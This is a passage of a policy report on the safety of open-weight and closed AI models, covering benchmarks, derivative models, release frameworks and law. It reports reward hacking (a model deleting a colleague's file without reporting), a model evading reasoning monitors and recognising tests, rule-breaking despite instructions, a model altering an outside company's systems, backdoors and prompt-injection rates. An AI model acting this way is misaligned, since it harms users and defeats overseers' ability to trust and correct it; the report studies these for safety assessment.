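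This is the company's claim about its own work, and the result depends on which requests the testers chose and what they considered unacceptable. A model could also reach 1% by refusing to discuss children at all, so a matching score for ordinary questions from parents and teachers would show whether the improvement had made the model less useful. The child safety score doesn't measure how the model handles requests about weapons or hacking.

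But the claim is plausible. In the NICT audit, Nvidia's derivative of the 8-billion-weight Llama, trained to screen content, gained 11.9 points on safety but lost 9.2 on harmless requests. Developers have a good chance of improving a particular kind of safety if they train for it and measure it before and after, neither of which the law firm in the earlier example did.

Inflection's result shows that volunteers needn't treat the original developer's safety level as the best available, even when that developer is Nvidia. But Inflection is a company, so its result isn't evidence that volunteers do this kind of work. The next person to fine-tune the model may still undo the improvement.

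### Who answers for a derivative?

A hospital might use a compressed copy of a Llama model that someone had fine-tuned for medicine, and the model might tell a patient how to take a fatal dose. Meta may have tested the original thoroughly. The person who fine-tuned it may have tested only its medical knowledge, and the person who compressed it only its speed. The hospital may have assumed that someone earlier had checked whether it still refused dangerous requests. Each of them would have acted reasonably, but nobody would have tested the safety of the version the patient used.

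Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains also make it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger). It is hard to find out where a model has spread, so a developer who discovers a fault may not know whom to warn.

Developers who build on a model can also drop its conditions of use. Pepe and colleagues looked at 17,365 GitHub projects that used models from Hugging Face and found several possible conflicts between a model's licence and the project's own. Some of the models had licences that require responsible use, but this condition does little good if the next developer republishes the work under terms that omit it.

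No one in the chain can do all the safety work, but some tasks clearly belong to particular people. The original developer has to run any worst-case tests before release, and could also publish some of its refusal examples for others to mix into their own training data. The person who fine-tunes the model knows which version it started from and what went into the training, and can compare its refusals before and after fine-tuning. Whoever deploys it knows who the users will be. Han and Takahashi want deployers to measure at least safety, and preferably all four of their scores, before deciding whether to use a derivative for anything important.

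Under this division, a volunteer has fairly little to do. Comparing a derivative with its original doesn't require virologists or a secure laboratory. The 15 tests in the NICT audit are public, and a model with one or two billion weights runs on an ordinary graphics card. A volunteer who published both sets of scores and the exact name of the starting model would give users more information about safety than nearly all the model cards in the audit do.

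## How do open-weight and closed models compare in independent tests?

The scores a volunteer publishes for a derivative model have the same weakness as a large lab's system card, because whoever published the results also chose the tests. Outside testers can give the same test to models from many developers. Several did so in 2026, and open-weight models usually did worse than the best closed ones, though the reasons are much less clear.

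### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a model that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

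Each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at every variant.

| Model | Weights | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
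| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but the two worst models were also closed, so openness can't fully explain the results. A single model's score also isn't a good guide to how careful its developer is in general. Google trained both Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 model that scored 8.0%, and their scores differ by nearly 55 points.

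Age may explain part of the difference between the open-weight models and the leaders. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, close to the best open-weight model's 16.6%, while its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%. If developers are learning to train this behaviour out, models that are several months behind will score worse even when their developers try just as hard.

The scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a score above 40%. The lowest score, GPT-6.2 Astra's, may also be misleading because the model shows signs of recognising tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI also says this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests.

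### Hidden instructions, and how many tries an attacker gets

The tracker also has a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content, such as a web page or email, that a model reads while working for someone else. The models rank in a different order on this benchmark. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%.

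Faisal describes the Nvidia figure as "94.3% of 15 attempts", which can't be literally right, since 14 successes out of 15 would be 93.3%. iAfrica's wording suggests a more natural reading, that at least one of up to 15 attacks worked in 94.3% of cases. That makes a large difference. If every attack had the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is:

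1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

A result of 94.3% would then correspond to a single-attack success rate of about 17%, and Argon's 2.3% to about 0.16%. Real attacks are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and several attacks may exploit the same weakness in a model. But the formula shows why two prompt-injection scores can't be compared fairly without knowing how many tries each test allowed.

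CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with Gray Swan, Britain's AISI and several labs on a paper about a public competition in this kind of attack. The 464 participants made more than 240,000 attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 open-weight and closed models. A rate of 8.5% is far lower than 94.3%, but it would still give an attacker a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts.

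The tracker also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and Gray Swan found that these weaken under sustained pressure.

### Who pays for the tracker

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes the full data for free. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its sales page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises its work for frontier labs. It therefore ranks some of the businesses it hopes to sell to. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and anyone can examine the data, but a tester with no customers in the industry would be more clearly independent.

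Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes one of the models on the tracker. Press accounts differ on their status, with Faisal describing them as future additions to the 17 and iAfrica reporting that Gray Swan is already releasing them. The collaboration doesn't seem to have won Nvidia favorable results, given how badly its model did on hidden instructions.

### A government test of GLM-5.2

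CAISI completed a more detailed comparison on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also includes results for two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. As a US agency assessing a Chinese company's product, CAISI has a political interest in the outcome, but it reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly, and several of its findings favour GLM-5.2.

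One of these involves prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and used the best one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to refine attacks against each model over many rounds. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

To test for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who relied on them might get less help than by asking directly.

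CAISI got a different result when it tested GLM-5.2 on ten tasks from a benchmark called ExploitBench. The model received a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. It had up to 300 turns and never refused. Its refusals seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious.

That is a weakness, because criminals can leave out their motives. But honest security researchers do the same kind of work, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models blocked its investigation. A model that refused every such task would score better on misuse tests but be less useful to defenders.

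GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was accurate, so a model could do badly on this test by giving detailed but wrong answers.

CAISI also looked for Z.ai's own figures and found none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. This is arguably more direct evidence about Z.ai's diligence than the model's scores are. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private, but a customer choosing GLM-5.2 on release day had no such results from the developer.

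### When one model refuses and another does not

SaferAI, a French non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of its tests.

SaferAI's result and CAISI's are compatible. CAISI got refusals when it stated a malicious purpose but none when it set a technical task, and SaferAI's evaluation also consisted of tasks. The Claude result is missing because a test can't measure a model's ability if the model refuses the tasks. Counting Claude's refusals as wrong answers would make it look less capable, when it may only have refused more often.

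CAISI tested two versions of the closed models. To measure ability, it used versions with their external filters switched off. On the full ExploitBench set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible steps towards a complete attack, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. To measure safeguards, CAISI used the public versions with their filters on.

An ordinary customer therefore could not get the 38.1% result from Claude Opus 4.8, whereas anyone with enough hardware could get GLM-5.2's 21.4%. The weaker model may well be more useful to an attacker. CAISI's safeguard results for open-weight models show the least an attacker could achieve, because CAISI tried only prompts and did not remove any model's refusals.

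Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable and no more likely to refuse. In September, CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular then tested it on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and refused none. In separate evaluations, leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12. The numbers of scenarios differ, so the tests were not identical, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

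Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory, which the rules allowed. Irregular then ran a separate evaluation that explicitly forbade this, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway. A developer who looked only at correct answers would have overestimated both the model's skill and how well it followed instructions.

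### Comparing a model with a whole service

Testers usually test a closed model as the public gets it, with filters around it, but they usually test an open-weight model by itself. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without adding filters, because someone who downloaded them would probably run them that way.

Suppose a closed model gives a harmful answer to 30% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers, so a tester sees harmful answers to 3% of requests. An open-weight model that complies with 20% of the requests will look almost seven times worse, although its developer did a better job of training it to refuse.

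These figures are invented, but filters do hide much of a model's vulnerability. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic disclosed in May 2026 that attackers hijacked its newest model in a web browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. OpenAI, Google and Meta published no comparable figure, so Anthropic's disclosure could easily make its model look like the weakest of the four.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) shows the mismatch most clearly. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic sells Claude as a competing product and tested it in its most protected form. The finding is still useful for judging what criminals can get hold of today. It is weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trained GLM-5.3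 carelessly, because Claude's filters may have stopped attacks that Claude's training alone would not have.

Whether to count filters depends on what the reader wants to know. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, has in mind a business that hosts an open-weight model itself and needs to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". For that business, testing the model without filters is appropriate. Judging which developer took more care is harder. Building a filter is part of a closed lab's diligence, but the filter works reliably only because the lab controls the service.

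This problem probably affects tests of reward hacking less than tests of misuse, since filters mostly look for dangerous subjects and deleting a colleague's file doesn't involve any. The tracker's reward-hacking scores may therefore be better evidence about training than its weapons scores are.

Closed models vary in safety even when they use filters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which the same basic attacks produced many universal jailbreaks for two leading closed models and none for two others. An average for closed models would hide this difference.

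Comparing results across testers is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single safety procedure that testers had applied consistently to the leading models. Testers assume different attackers, allow different numbers of tries and use different judges to score answers. Many also omit margins of error. The paper cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends separate reporting of a model's ability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness about risks. This seems sensible, given how differently Google's models rank on cheating and on hidden instructions.

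### The missing community models

The open-weight models in these tests come almost entirely from companies. iAfrica reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly on reward hacking, and the three that CAISI tested came from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues) compares Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. We can't infer from these results how Apertus, OLMo or K2 would do.

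This choice is reasonable because testers have limited time, and a model near the frontier can do more damage than one that is years behind.

To isolate the effect of a developer's safety work, testers would have to compare community models with company models of about the same size, age and ability, all with open weights and running without filters. They would need to give attackers the same number of tries on each model and use questions that no developer had seen. They should also include harmless requests, as Scale AI's *Fortress* does by pairing each dangerous prompt with a similar innocent one, so that a model doesn't seem safer just because it refuses too much.

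The closest comparison so far is a HarmBench test by the Swiss team that developed Apertus. Apertus and OLMo 3 scored between two company models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The team was testing its own model against only a few others, and the models differed in size, but the results are not evidence that community models as a group refuse less reliably than company models.

In a stricter experiment, a university and a company would each post-train a copy of the same base model with the same amount of computing, and an outside group would test both. Any difference in the results would then come from the post-training. The audit of Llama and Qwen derivatives came fairly close to this, though the volunteers who made most of those models were rarely trying to improve safety.

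Even that experiment would measure only the safety work that affects a model's weights. If reviewers find that a model is dangerous and persuade the developer not to release it, outside tests of released models won't reflect that decision.

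## What shared resources and rules could make up for what small developers lack?

Volunteers who have just trained a language model can give it a multiple-choice test the same afternoon. They will find it much harder to get a virologist's help, rent enough chips to train the model as an attacker would, or obtain unpublished test questions. They may also have no one with the authority to delay a release. Other organisations can lend expertise, chips and questions more easily than they can lend authority. Most proposals for governing open-weight models are partly attempts to create that authority.

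### Borrowing experts

Governments employ many of the people who can judge whether a model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base international safety standards on the existing network of government AI institutes. It lists institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States has CAISI. Switzerland, home to Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates, home to K2, are not on the list, and the Apertus team found its outside testers elsewhere.

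A project in the right country may still struggle to get an institute's attention. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, observe that the institutes have quite different priorities, as Britain's concentrates on frontier models while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. An institute with several frontier models to test has good reason to put a volunteer project's weaker model last. AISI worked with EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance*, but as a research partner rather than as a provider of tests that any developer can book.

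Non-profit testers such as SecureBio, METR and Apollo have the right skills too, but the large labs also want their time. Even OpenAI's flagship model got only three days of testing by Apollo before release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) suggests that a small developer that gets an expert's time should ask for help choosing its training data carefully and for a full-access audit, in which testers receive the weights and can alter the model themselves. The institute's researchers think these techniques are the most valuable. Community developers have an advantage here because a company may hesitate to give outsiders its weights and training data, while a fully open project would publish them anyway.

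### Paying for the computing

The cost depends heavily on how much of a worst-case test the developer wants to run. For most models, FAR.AI's free safety gap toolkit needs only one machine with eight high-end chips. If renting a chip cost $3 an hour, an invented but plausible price, three days would cost:

8 chips × 72 hours × $3 = $1,728

A volunteer group could raise that much from its members. Training the model to be as dangerous as possible would be harder to fund, since OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing.

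Grants could pay for some safety work. Thinking Machines has announced safety grants for people who study fine-tuning on Tinker, its hosted service, but did not say how much it would give. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on future funding. Google's donation to Marin and the public supercomputer behind Apertus show that small developers can get large amounts of computing for training. A funder could reasonably require them to reserve a small share of it for safety tests.

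Hosted fine-tuning like Tinker's could also give a developer some evidence about misuse before it publishes a model's weights. Thinking Machines would start with a limited group of defenders, add vetted safety researchers who can study the model's internal activity, and then give the public monitored access. If an unexpected kind of misuse appeared, the developer could still keep the weights private.

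Volunteers would need a company to do this for them. The company would have to load an unreleased model, pay to run it, and employ people to check the records for abuse. It might do that for a model that would attract paying customers, but probably not for one in a minority language. The evidence would also be incomplete, because careful criminals would wait until they could download the model.

### Sharing test questions

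Good test questions are expensive to write, but developers can share them for free. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and any developer can now use the questions free. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes another shared resource, Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia released on the code-sharing site GitHub on 1 December 2026. It combines a common list of risks with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance helped develop it. Nvidia founded the alliance in July 2026, and it has since moved to the Linux Foundation.

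Volunteers could use these tools, but Nvidia and Microsoft designed the underlying list mainly for businesses. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the list divides 30 risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. A bank choosing a chatbot would want to know about all of them. No category is devoted to biological or chemical weapons, although some of the 30 risks may cover them.

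The alliance's other work is mostly about protecting software. In early September its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had one proposal open for comment, a confidential exchange where organisations could report AI incidents and near misses. This could be quite useful to a small developer that can't see how people use its model, though the developer would learn of a problem only after release. The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?* reports that the alliance also wants public and private money for shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and red-teaming tools. That is a sensible request, but the tools have not been funded yet, so volunteers can't use them.

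Published tests also lose value because models may learn the answers in training, as Astra apparently did with some known software flaws. A developer needs some questions that have never been online. The large labs have written many, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent when the alliance launched.

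If a test's secret questions were sent to every volunteer group that asked, they would soon become public. It would be safer for the developer to send its model to the holder of the questions, who could run the test and return only the scores. Government institutes are well placed to do this. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing them with national security agencies, so that evaluators could draw on classified information and pass on guidance without revealing it.

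### Three ways to decide on a release

After a model is tested, someone still has to act on the results. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that each developer decides alone whether to publish weights, with no shared standard. Similarly, Zhang writes that British and American agencies have recognised that withholding weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for making it happen.

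The UK AI Security Institute's guidance gives developers a set of options, including audits, data filtering, widening access in stages, checking who the users are, replacing a faulty model with a safer one, and not publishing the weights of a high-risk model. It leaves developers to decide how much risk is too much. The guidance comes with an example checklist that developers can use to describe what they did. A volunteer could fill in such a checklist in an evening, and users could learn a good deal from any answers left blank.

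Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how much safety its developer has demonstrated. Under their tiered scheme, most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other researchers could use it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could run experiments but not copy the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

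One proposal would have government institutes take the lead in setting the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. That is better than letting developers choose their own, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is where to set them. The proposal also acknowledges that restricted access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Volunteer projects generally lack the permanent staff that biobanks use to vet applicants.

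The most detailed proposal comes from Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because even altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

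Reviewers choose a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a skilled attacker has altered it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, since the developer of a closed model has other ways to prevent misuse. This seems right. But they ask reviewers to judge the four factors together without a formula, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Society's resilience is also hard to take into account. They say a release may be acceptable in a resilient society but not in a fragile one, even though people in both can download the same file.

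The framework's example of a staged release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered access through a service, and published the weights after completing its evaluations. Irregular later found that the model refused none of its simulated attacks. Z.ai may have judged that the benefits to defenders justified the release, but the framework doesn't specify what result would have led the company to keep the weights private.

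### Trying the proposals on volunteers

Suppose 30 volunteers train a 30-billion-parameter model on donated chips. An outside tester then finds that the model gives serious help with malware once its refusals are removed. Ten of the volunteers want to hold the model back, and 20 want to release it.

| Proposal | Who would judge | Who would pay | If the volunteers published anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
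| British guidance | The volunteers, with auditors if they could find any | The volunteers or a donor | Nothing would happen |
| Tiered release | Testers or the volunteers, using thresholds from government institutes | Mostly the developer, who would have to run any restricted access | Nothing, unless a government had made the standard binding |
| Three zones | The volunteers, with an outside audit for a model at the frontier | The developer, with some of the work falling to hosting platforms | Platforms could restrict the model, but copies would remain |

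The volunteers would probably face only light requirements under the three-zone framework, which Tse and colleagues wrote for models near the frontier. For models well below it, they recommend simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. Someone would still have to establish that a model and its altered versions are well below the frontier, and the $1,728 test would be a reasonable way to do that.

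None of the proposals gives the ten cautious members much power. They could have gained some by agreeing on rules before training began, when nobody was yet attached to a finished model. The group could have required a named outsider to approve any release, and stored the weights where no single member could copy them. This approach requires few resources, but it wouldn't work for a project like INTELLECT-2, whose contributors all hold copies of the weights.

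### What hosting platforms can enforce

Hosting platforms have some of the authority that volunteer groups lack. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope as the places where people find models and outsiders can inspect them. Once a developer has published the weights, these sites and the companies that run the models for others have to take over identity checks and monitoring.

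A platform could require developers to name the model they started from, report the results of testing their model with refusals removed, or accept a short delay while someone checks a worrying result. Hugging Face currently accepts models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of these based on gpt-oss alone. Some have legitimate uses in research and defence, so deleting them all would be a mistake. Requiring an identity check for access to the most capable ones would be a milder step.

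Platforms can also help users check that they have the right file. Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small Qwen model, using a public dataset and one rented chip. When the trigger appeared, the altered model leaked a project's passwords and keys. Behavioural tests could easily miss this, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise businesses to check a developer's cryptographic signature, which shows whether anyone has changed the file since the developer signed it. Any volunteer can sign a release. The signature stops an attacker from passing off a tampered copy as the volunteer's work, but it doesn't show that the original was safe.

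MacCarthy thinks governments could enforce a ban on dangerous open-weight models through the companies that distribute and host them. Most people download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to US law. A ban would make the model less attractive to ordinary users, though it wouldn't remove every copy. He accepts that companies and customers abroad would be harder to regulate, and wants the United States and China to cooperate on this.

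Cutting off cloud services would restrict the use of large models much more than small ones. Very few people can run a model with a trillion weights on their own equipment, so most would lose access to it. A model with 30 billion weights runs on a good workstation, and people can share copies directly with each other. Platforms therefore have the least control over models of the size that volunteers tend to make, although these are also the models least likely to be dangerous.

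Hosting platforms also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It would then own the main site for open-weight models while publishing its own models, helping to write the safety tests, and selling the chips the models run on. These overlapping roles are a good reason not to make the platform the only judge of model safety.

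### What the law asks of small developers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models available in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. *Deep Ignorance*'s models took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, which is below that threshold.

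Developers above that line normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties but not from the other two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, so a university that forbids commercial use out of caution may have to write the documentation after all.

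The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than that figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and keep it secure.

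A simple rule gives the approximate number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weight takes roughly four more.

The Swiss team trained the first 70-billion-weight Apertus model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

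6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is 63% of the EU's limit. Later training also counts towards the total, and a model of this size could train on nearly 9 trillion more tokens before crossing the limit. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, would cross it after about 4.4 trillion tokens if it used every weight for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so it could take far more tokens to cross the limit. Still, well-funded public projects are now close enough to the limit that they have to do the calculation.

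California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and does not exempt open-weight models. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. A 70-billion-weight model would need about 238 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, nearly 16 times as many as the first Apertus was trained on.

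Volunteers who alter other people's models are even less likely to face legal duties. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes responsible for it as a developer only after using at least a third as much computing as the original training. For the first Apertus, that means training on about 5 trillion tokens. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing, so the person who makes the most dangerous change to a model may have no duties as its developer. Months of work to improve the model's Italian could conceivably create those duties.

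MacCarthy attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the federal government's voluntary review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a trade group. Officials had talked of restricting Chinese open models, and the campaign defended open models in general. He also doubts that the review is voluntary, because a company that refuses to take part could face export controls.

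### Should open models be exempt?

The best argument for exempting small open projects is that they could not afford to comply. A requirement to hire biologists, run adversarial tests and investigate incidents might cost OpenAI a tiny part of its budget and use up all of Marin's. Such a requirement would probably reduce the number of community models with little gain in safety, since an attacker could download a stronger model from a company. Some requirements are also poorly suited to open releases. A developer can't guard weights that it has already published, and it learns of incidents only if someone reports them.

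MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. He cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he sees no sense in a rule that would let that version skip the checks version 1.1 would face.

Supporters of an exemption reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy points out that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it through the company's service or training another model on its answers. But a company can close an account it catches doing this, and a copied model is often weaker than the original. A better answer is that a rule could require a worst-case test, which doesn't depend on the safeguards.

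The two sides are partly talking about different developers. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would exempt nearly every community project without mentioning open weights. An exemption for open weights as such mainly benefits companies like Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai, which can afford tests. California's approach therefore seems fairer than the reported federal one, at least to small developers.

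Thresholds based on computing will miss some dangerous models, however, because developers are learning to get more ability from the same number of operations, and a small model can learn a good deal from a larger one's answers. A low-cost test would catch some of these models. Every developer above a modest size could remove its model's refusals, run a standard set of questions and publish the score. Only a high score would lead to a review by experts such as a virologist, which a government institute could provide free to non-profits at taxpayers' expense. Volunteer projects would still pay for the test itself, which takes three days on eight chips.
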